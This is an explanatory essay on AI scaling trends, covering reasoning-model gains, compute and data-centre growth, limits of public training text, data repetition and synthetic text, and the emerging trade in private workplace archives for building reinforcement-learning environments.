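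OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning on a model that size is slow, and each change to the method needs testing. Reinforcement learning also needs many good tasks, which take time to design. Competitors were already ahead in coding, so OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

Two other pairs of models show what reasoning training can add to roughly the same pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, using about 18% more total compute. METR's task-length estimate is 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1, although the ranges overlap. Epoch AI assumes that xAI's Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning, which would put its total compute at 1.1 to 1.8 times Grok 3's. Grok 4 scored 8.7 points higher. If those assumptions are right, xAI gained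 about as much from less than doubling its training compute as it had from the previous 10- to 15-fold increase. Part of Grok 4's gain came from the extra inference that reasoning models use.

The change shows up in the overall trend. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best index scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and found that in April 2024 progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15, a 90% acceleration. The speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the fit depends on only 17 record-setting models. METR's measure shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

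OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, 24 days after the end of Epoch AI's range for the turning point, 19 August. The mismatch may be a product of the method. The two lines had to meet, so they could bend but not jump, and a sudden rise in September could have pulled the bend earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including one that allowed a jump, by how well each predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On three of four measures of ability, the curve that allowed a jump predicted best. It used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

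The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to score. There was also little WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

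The first reasoning models came from a new use of compute that started from almost nothing and could therefore grow very fast, not from a step-change in total training compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the pretraining budget to matching it in eight months, after which each further increase would cost as much as any other increase in training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this growth to end within about a year. If it has, the index doesn't show it yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 from 13 months earlier.

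### Epoch AI's forecast for 2025

In the same early-2025 essay that explained the pause, Epoch AI predicted that the next generation of leading models would use around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as much as GPT-4. Based on that increase and a further ten months of algorithmic progress, it expected AI to improve more by the end of 2025 than it had in the two years since GPT-4.

Its median forecasts were too high on two benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast for the best score by the end of the year was around 75%. OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 that December, excluding an even harder tier added during the year. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real problems in open-source software, the forecast was 90%, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

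The broader prediction came closer to being right. The best score on the index rose 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and another 11.7 points in the 11 months from o1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Progress sped up, but the second gain was smaller than the first, and the prediction was that it would be larger.

One likely reason is that the leading models didn't get the step up in compute that the forecast assumed. GPT-5 used perhaps a fifth of the expected amount. Grok 4 used more than expected, at a cost Epoch AI estimates at $490 million, but still scored below GPT-5. Developers had found that they could improve models more cheaply through post-training, which weakened the case for spending ten times more on pretraining that year.

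The forecast was also partly wrong about which skills would improve. It predicted large gains in mathematics and contest programming, and much smaller gains in agents' ability to stay on course through long tasks. Contest programming improved as predicted. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals, one more than the best human team. But agents also improved quickly. METR's task-length estimate rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The second figure is very uncertain (the range is 109 to 1,225 minutes), and these are mostly software tasks, but even the bottom of that range is nearly double the February estimate. Knowing the exact size of the coming step in compute wouldn't have been enough to predict this, because so much depended on what kind of training developers used it for.

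### The latest figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, but there appear to be no firm public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Even the figures for 2025 are often guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels this speculative because it is based mainly on the likely compute of Anthropic's smaller models and of rivals such as Grok 3.

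Data centres are easier to track because they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record passed between several companies, and up to May 2026 no new record was more than double the last. Individual sites grow in bigger steps. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, doubled to the equivalent of about 510,000 H100 chips in May 2026, and Epoch AI's timeline shows it doubling again in November. The largest known site is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

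Colossus 2 could support a training run with about 12 times the compute of Grok 4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Colossus 2 has about four times that site's capacity, so it could do around 280 in the same time, or 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. A single run of that size would hardly count as a step, because fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's release already leads to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The whole site may also not be available for one run, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among its users.

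The growth in training compute will get harder to sustain, because part of it has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

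The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, or by devoting more of their own to training. Epoch AI warns that they could become unable to increase their share within a few years, and chip production would then have to speed up for scaling to continue at the old pace. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

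## What happens when public text stops growing

Training text has a tighter limit than chips do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year. At some point developers will have used most of the public text stock, meaning the openly available, human-written text that is good enough to train on. For bigger training runs, they will then have to reuse old text or find a substitute.

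### How much public text there is

Epoch AI's estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the team revised heavily in 2024. It starts with the web pages that search engines can find. Google's index holds about 250 billion of them, though the plausible range runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

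250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The team's own simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text does little to improve a model. In one of the experiments that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the raw text. They concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text (after removing duplicates) without much loss of performance. Keeping 20% would leave about 100 trillion distinct tokens.

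The last step multiplies the stock by three to five, which Villalobos and colleagues did because a model can learn more from a second pass through the same text. Epoch AI's well-known estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, therefore counts the same text several times.

To estimate when developers would use all the public text, the team averaged two projections. One extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from a typical size of 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other calculated how much text developers would need from the compute they used. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs √(20C/6) tokens, so four times the compute requires only twice the text. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. The median date for full use was 2028, with an 80% interval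 from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would use it all sooner, in 2027 with five times the recommended tokens per parameter and in 2025 with a hundred times.

In 2022 the team predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, which was too pessimistic. The team then learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and papers, which made its estimate of the stock five times larger. It also learned that training on the same text repeatedly does less harm than it had thought.

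Training sets have also grown more slowly than the 2024 projection. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would give about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion, and several other models from that year used less. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 19.7 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) about 12.5 trillion, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish these figures, so their models may be closer to the projection.

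*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually informative because it separates distinct tokens from repeated ones. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct. Its developers went through their code an average of 2.3 times, their scientific and technical text 2.1 times, and their English web pages 1.5 times. They had more web text in other languages than they used. They wanted more of the most useful kinds of text, though they weren't short of text in general.

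### Larger models on the same text

With the text fixed, a developer can still make the model bigger. The scaling law can show how much that would help, but it needs better constants than the original ones. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it had stopped too early, and they had rounded the constants too much. Taken literally, those constants call for about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit agrees with the 20, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also supports:

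L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's data penalty from 0.16 to about 0.08, so ten times more text would have helped that model only about half as much as the old constants imply.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 trillion parameters once through 100 trillion distinct tokens. That takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and the largest known data centre could supply it. The table shows what happens if the model grows and the text doesn't. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same reduction in loss if the model and the text could grow together.

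| Parameters | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Equivalent balanced increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 1× | 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.851 | 1× |
| 50 trillion | 10× | 0.008 | 0.016 | 1.841 | 7× |
| 500 trillion | 100× | 0.004 | 0.016 | 1.837 | 24× |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.016 | 1.833 | 77× |

With the text fixed, the first tenfold increase in model size works nearly as well as balanced growth in model size and text. The second is much less efficient, and no model, however large, gets below a loss of 1.833. A balanced run could reach that loss with 77 times the original compute and about nine times the text. Epoch AI did a similar calculation with the older scaling law and found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of about two more tenfold increases in compute before progress stopped. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 77-fold increase represents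 2.7 years of progress, but a developer with no more text would need unlimited compute to get the full gain.

The losses are very uncertain. The standard error on the first constant, 1.8172, is 0.03, which is almost as large as the most the starting model's loss could still fall. The last column doesn't depend on that constant, but it assumes that the law holds for models hundreds of times larger than any used to fit it.

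There is also some evidence that the law is wrong, when text is scarce, to treat the penalty for limited data as the same for models of every size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty grew with model size in experiments on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The table therefore probably overstates how well the larger models would perform.

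### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much extra epochs, or full passes through the training text, improve a model. One of the larger models trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained for one epoch on 178 billion distinct tokens.

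They summarised their results as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to one on about 10.5 times as much. More repetition cannot raise this multiple above 16.

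But some models get worse with repetition, which the formula can't describe. A model that goes through a small amount of text too many times starts memorising it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary scaling law and adds a penalty for this. The simplest version of the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text.

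They then tested the two approaches with the same compute and 500 million distinct tokens. Muennighoff's formula gave a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs. The new law gave one with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs. The larger model predicted held-out text better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 17.7 against 19.3.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text directly. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Training for that many epochs is equivalent to having roughly 2.5 to 5.5 times as much fresh text, which is consistent with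 the factor of three to five that Epoch AI's estimate assumes.

However, larger models did best with less repetition. When the amount of distinct text stayed the same, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. So bigger models and more epochs, the two obvious ways to use more compute without new text, partly work against each other.

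Better training methods can reduce the damage. One is weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, these changes would match the standard method using 5.17 times less text. One small model trained to imitate eight others retained 83% of the gain from averaging, so a developer could keep much of the benefit without running all eight.

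A fivefold saving in data would equal almost two years of growth in training sets at the old rate. But the main experiments used only 200 million tokens, 1/500,000 of the estimated stock of distinct text, so the claim that the saving would persist at larger scale is an extrapolation.

Claims for data-saving methods also depend on what they are compared with. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when data is limited, diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, do better than ordinary models, which learn by predicting the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced that advantage on a small dataset, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. The advantage disappeared when they gave both models strong weight decay, which brought the losses to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. Hiding some tokens during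 ordinary training still helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

AI models can generate plenty of new text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or nearly 50 trillion tokens a year. Paying people to write it would be much harder. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

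The best-supported way to use generated text is to have a model rewrite real documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model turns each web page into several articles in the style of Wikipedia, and the training set mixes these with the originals. The model being trained gets the same content in different words, which gives it less opportunity to memorise the text than exact repetition does.

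Rewriting can also recover text that a quality filter would discard. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a model trained on half high-quality text and half rewritten low-quality pages scored 1.17 points higher on later tests than one trained only on the high-quality text. If rewriting could recover an eighth of the roughly 400 trillion tokens that Epoch AI's filter discards, the usable stock would grow by half. This scenario is speculative, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as usable.

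*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters trained on rewritten text beat one with 8 billion trained on Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset. Its authors work for a data-curation company, so independent replication would be welcome. They warn that carelessly generated text can help little or even do harm. They also found that better rewriting models didn't reliably produce better training text, which is some evidence that the gains come from more than copying a stronger model's knowledge.

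Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Solar Open's developers were short of good Korean text, so they generated 4.5 trillion tokens with other models. Synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the training mix in later phases.

### When training on generated text goes wrong

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality that can follow when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one. Chance alone can cause some of it. If an expression appears in one document in a million, and each model copies the frequencies in its training set perfectly and then writes a million documents for the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of those documents contains the expression. No later model can then learn it. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 73%. Real models also add errors, which the next generation learns.

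According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when every generation after the first trains only on synthetic data. Real data help prevent this by keeping rare expressions in the training set, however badly the last model reproduced them. Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes results showing that keeping all earlier data, including the real data, stops errors from growing without limit. It also describes work that finds collapse even with mixed data, and an argument that keeping old data only delays the problem. Part of the dispute may be over whether it counts as collapse when the error levels off but stays larger than it would be with real data alone.

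*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that enough human data can prevent collapse, but that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied and a small fixed share may not be enough. Rewriting human documents avoids the worst case because each round starts from the originals. The risk is greater if developers collect AI-written web pages and mistake them for human text, particularly if they also discard older text.

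### Tasks that a program can score

Mathematics, programming and games offer another source of training data, because a program can check a model's attempts and the correct ones can be used for training. The checker adds information the model didn't have by identifying which answers are right. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems.

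This turns compute into data, and harder tasks take more compute per correct solution. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 32 attempts will produce at least one correct solution 97% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the same 32 attempts will usually produce nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model finds hard but can sometimes solve, and some developers now build such tasks from workplace records.

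Training on scored tasks also doesn't remove the need for text. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor, 2026) describes tests on a smaller model in which more pretraining on code led to better results after reinforcement learning, which fits the results from the chess models. It is still unclear how far training on scored tasks extends to work that is hard to score, such as essays or legal advice.

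### Has a shortage slowed progress so far?

The limited supply of public text has probably not constrained AI training by much, at least in English. Even if all of Grok 4's estimated compute had gone into pretraining, the Chinchilla recipe would call for only about 41 trillion tokens, less than half the estimated stock of distinct text. Beam's repetition was also mild. It reduced the model's effective data by less than 2%, according to the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

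Training sets are smaller than the old trend predicted, but the refitted law suggests that this has little effect on loss. Under that law, raising V4-Pro's training set from 33 trillion tokens to the projected 58 trillion would lower its loss by about 0.004, compared with Chinchilla's advantage of about 0.026 over Gopher. These estimates treat all text alike, though, and extra code or scientific writing might help much more than extra text does on average.

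Text is already scarce in many languages other than English. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that most have several orders of magnitude less than the largest models need. In English, the more likely reason training sets fell behind is that developers found better uses for their compute in post-training. The Epoch index kept rising at its usual pace, but much of that rise came from reasoning models, so it can't show whether pretraining would have contributed more with better text.

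The limit is close enough to matter in the next few years. On the fivefold trend, a pretraining run would reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a run of that size would need about 115 trillion tokens, slightly more than the estimated stock of distinct public text.

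## Private data: how much exists and what it could add

Most of what people write never reaches the public web. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a 2025 essay by Trask and Strahm published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, therefore argues that AI developers' problem is access to data rather than a real shortage of it. The essay estimates that the world has 180 to 200 zettabytes of digitised data. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and the training sets whose sizes Trask and Strahm could find came to at most 180 terabytes.

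Their figures imply an even larger ratio than the one in the title. The largest training set in their comparison, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 30 trillion tokens. They convert this to 180 terabytes, so 180 zettabytes would be a billion times as much. But hardly any of those zettabytes are text, and most of that data no longer exists.

### What the zettabytes contain

The lower figure matches a forecast by IDC, a market research firm. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* says that people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020, and predicts growth of 23% a year, which gives about 181 zettabytes in 2025. This is the amount for a single year, and IDC found that less than 2% of the new data from 2020 survived into 2021. The total capacity of the world's storage devices, including unused space, was 6.7 zettabytes in 2020. At IDC's predicted growth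 rate it would be about 16 zettabytes in 2025, far too little to hold a stock of 180.

Most of the yearly total also consists of copies. IDC counted about nine bytes of copied data for every new byte in 2020, and expected ten by 2024. Much of the rest comes from machines. In an earlier forecast, IDC expected connected devices to create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, mostly from video devices such as surveillance cameras. That was nearly half of the 175 zettabytes it then predicted for that year.

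Two attempts to count private text give much smaller numbers: Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), which works through every major source of text, and an appendix by Villalobos and colleagues.

| Kind of text | Educating Silicon | Villalobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,200 trillion tokens (five years' worth) | 625 trillion (one year's worth) |
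| Instant messages | 650 trillion (three years' worth) | over 1,000 trillion |
| Facebook | 140 trillion | 100 trillion |
| All closed platforms | no estimate | 760 trillion |
| Private code | 20 trillion | no estimate |

The email estimates depend on how many emails contain original writing. People and machines send over 300 billion emails a day. Educating Silicon excludes spam and extra recipients, which leaves 11 billion, while Villalobos and colleagues assume a tenth of the total is original, or about 30 billion. Both assume about 50 words per email.

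Villalobos and colleagues seem to have made an error in their estimate for instant messages. They convert an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but a token is shorter than a word, and their own ratio of tokens to words gives about 7. Correcting this raises their estimate of yearly messages from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, close to the 285 trillion that Educating Silicon's assumptions imply. The estimate for all closed platforms is the weakest. It comes from dividing a platform's text by its share of web traffic, which gives 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook and 140 trillion using Reddit.

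Email, messages and Facebook posts total about 2,000 trillion tokens, according to Educating Silicon's figures. That much text would take up 8 petabytes, or about one part in 20 million of the 180 zettabytes, but it is still about 60 times as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Compute would also be a problem, even if the zettabytes were all text. Trask and Strahm argue that no developer can be secretly using 10 to 100 times more data than its rivals, because that would take 10 to 100 times more compute. By the same reasoning, training a model like V4-Pro on one pass through 180 zettabytes of text would take about 900 million times the compute of V4-Pro's original training run. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would take about 13 years to reach that level.

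### What the text would be worth in pretraining

If a developer somehow got all 2,000 trillion tokens and a fifth of them were good enough to train on, the same share as for web pages, it would gain 400 trillion usable tokens. Together with the estimated 100 trillion tokens of distinct public text, that would give the developer five times as much text as public sources alone.

The refitted scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the private text would add. In the earlier example of a model with 5 trillion parameters, ten times the compute would be worth a balanced sevenfold increase without the extra text and about a tenfold increase with it. A hundred times the compute would be worth a balanced 24-fold increase without the text and about a 93-fold increase with it. The private text would therefore matter little at first, but would be worth about a fourfold increase in compute once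 budgets had grown a hundredfold. On the current trend, compute grows fourfold in about ten months. Using a different method, Villalobos and colleagues reached the similar estimate that data from closed platforms and messaging apps would delay a data bottleneck by about a year and a half.

Both estimates assume private text is as useful as web text, which is doubtful for six-word messages that make sense only to the people in the conversation. They also assume one developer could get all of it. Epoch AI thought large-scale use of private messages was unlikely because of legal obstacles and because competing companies own the platforms.

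The most plausible exception is a company that already holds a large share of the private data. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail contains about 400 trillion tokens of text. If a fifth were usable, Google could almost double its stock of distinct text without getting data from another company. But it would have to ask its users for permission or risk their finding out that it had used their email without asking. In November 2025, Google said that it doesn't use Gmail messages to train its Gemini models.

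### What public text leaves out

The better argument for private data is that it covers things people rarely publish. In chats with AI products, for example, users say what they want done and often tell the model what it got wrong. A 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week that July. If the average message had 50 tokens (a guess), users were writing about 47 trillion tokens a year, more than V4-Pro's training set.

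Developers already train on some private data. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but left out business customers' data by default. The business default excludes many of the chats in which professionals do their most demanding work.

Company messages and tickets (records of a task or fault and who dealt with it) show how people reach a result, including the failed approaches and arguments over which customer to prioritize that a finished report usually leaves out. Companies also hold most of the world's code. Educating Silicon estimates that private code amounts to about 20 trillion tokens, although much of it has probably been lost, compared with less than 1 trillion tokens of publicly accessible code. Code is among the kinds of text that AI developers already repeat most in training, so they could use more of it.

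Recordings of computer work can capture the exact keys and clicks, which a video tutorial doesn't show and a model needs to learn to use the software itself. In 2022, OpenAI paid people to play about 2,000 hours of Minecraft while it recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs. It used this small private dataset to train a model that could infer the key presses in 70,000 hours of online video, which made the much larger public dataset usable. Employers could record office work in the same way, but their staff may object. Meta paused a plan to track its own employees for AI training after an internal backlash, according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*.

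Expert-written tasks mostly don't exist until a developer pays for them. A lawyer or doctor writes a realistic problem and either an example of a good answer or a marking guide. Mercor, a company that hires such experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Trask and Strahm think this approach brings only incremental gains at high cost, because knowledge moves slowly from people's heads into models.

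Health records cover patients over many years, so they connect symptoms and treatments with later outcomes, whereas medical papers mostly report averages or unusual cases. Trask and Strahm also point to financial transactions and factory sensor readings, which organisations check because they rely on them. Such records could be very useful for specialised models, but there is little evidence that they would make a language model more capable in general.

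### The trade in workplace archives

The market for internal data from defunct startups grew quickly in 2026. SimpleClosure, a US company that helps startups shut down, also sells their code, emails and Slack messages. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports nearly 100 deals in the year to April, with payouts of $10,000 to $100,000. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* reports a total of a little over $1 million, so a typical deal was probably near the bottom of that range. VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026) reports that the count had passed 150 by October.

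Older and larger companies are paid more for their data. The captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, according to the Forbes article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Small (2026) reports in *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* that the data broker micro1 pays up to a few million dollars and that small companies rarely qualify.

The largest known sale of private data involves Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google won the auction for the airline's internal data in August. Mercor had bid $7.5 million. The archive holds about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 30 million lines of code, but no passenger records. *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (Novaknown, 2026) also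 lists 20.6 million shared documents. The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, which still needed a judge's approval as of 11 November.

The price is too high for buying text in bulk. The archive holds about 40 billion tokens, based on Educating Silicon's averages for emails and messages and an assumed 1,000 words per document. That is roughly 0.1% of V4-Pro's training set, and adding it would lower the model's loss by about 0.00001. At $250 per million tokens, a training set as large as V4-Pro's would cost about $8 billion.

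Buyers pay more for records that are linked to each other. Highload's *Data-брокери на руїнах стартапів* reports that tasks linked to the code that completed them sell for more than ordinary documents. Archives from health and finance companies also sell for more, according to Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack*.

The employees who wrote the messages usually have no say in the sale, because the employer owns the workspace. SimpleClosure's terms require the seller to declare that it has obtained any consent the law requires, but Arab48's *بعد إغلاقها* (2026) notes that such a clause doesn't prove the seller did so. Sellers also promise to remove personal details, but Micro1's chief executive admits that this process isn't foolproof. A serious leak could quickly shrink the supply of data.

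### How an archive becomes a training environment

Developers want these archives largely for reinforcement learning environments, in which an AI agent practises office tasks and a program scores the agent's work. Suppose an airline's archive contains a ticket saying that crew schedules won't load, a chat in which two engineers discuss the cause, and the code change that fixed the problem. A company could build an environment from these records as follows.

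It first replaces names and other personal details, using the same substitute for each one throughout, so that "Employee 4071" in the chat is still the person who wrote the fix. It then loads the records into working copies of the email, chat and ticketing software, and restores everything to how it was on the morning before the repair. The agent gets the ticket and has to find the relevant messages, work out the cause and change the code. Finally, a program checks the agent's code with tests that the original code failed and the engineers' fix passed.

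The task can't be done if the links between the records are broken. This is why the Spirit sale requires the scrubbing to preserve "referential integrity", as Constantin (2026) describes in *Spirit Airlines data*. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* explains that emails, IT tickets and code revisions will stay connected after the names are removed. Those links could also make it easier to identify people.

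Some tasks, such as replying to an angry supplier, can't be graded by running a test, so an environment builder might ask an expert to write a marking guide. Nick Heiner, who builds environments at Surge AI, looks for archives with disagreements and difficult decisions. According to VirasoroVirtual, he thinks one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined.

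Developers can also invent a company and its records. AfterQuery sells ready-made settings such as "Finance World" and "Tax World", and micro1 has built a mock holding company. Invented records are easier to share than real ones, but they tend to be tidier and contain mistakes such as references to dates that don't exist.

Futurism questions whether an agent can learn well from a failed business. The failure would be a serious problem if the agent simply copied the company's employees. It matters less in an environment with a sound test, because the agent is rewarded for fixing the schedules whether or not the airline sold tickets well.

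Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending up to $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments, so the archives are a small part of the cost. Much of the work is turning them into good tasks.

### Has private data made models better?

Nobody has published tests comparing workplace archives with the alternatives, according to Arab48, which credits MIT Technology Review with the point. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same compute and the same number of tasks, one in environments built from real archives and one in invented environments, and then try both on work from companies that neither had seen. Without such results, buyers have to guess what an archive is worth. According to Heiner, they offer very different prices for similar material, based on how many useful tasks they expect to get out of it.

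There is better evidence for the value of other kinds of private data. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from customers, with example answers and rankings from hired workers. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version, called InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new models improved on many kinds of request, but mainly at doing what users asked, and their scores on some standard language tests fell. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the customers' prompts and how much from the workers' answers.

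Cursor's coding product, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is a more direct example. Cursor trained the model behind it on whether users accepted or rejected the suggestions. In September 2025, it said the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. Cursor reported these figures about its own product, and the gain may not extend beyond predicting edits.

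The cleanest comparison comes from medicine. In 2023, researchers at New York University trained a small language model on 4.1 billion words of notes about 387,000 patients in the university's hospitals, then tested how well it predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Given one patient who was readmitted and one who wasn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who was readmitted about 80% of the time. Similar models trained on general text or biomedical papers were two to three percentage points worse. But a model trained on clinical notes from elsewhere did about as well as the university's, so the benefit came from training on clinical notes in general, rather than on the university's own.

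A developer that buys data for one field may get a lead there, but a much stronger general model can erase it, as the case of BloombergGPT shows. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. It beat others of similar size on financial tasks and was about level with them on general ones. Most of the financial text came from the web, so this was only partly a test of private data. Later that year, other researchers found that GPT-4, with no special training in finance, did better than BloombergGPT on several of the same financial tests. GPT-4 had been trained with roughly a hundred times as much compute.

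### Relevance and volume

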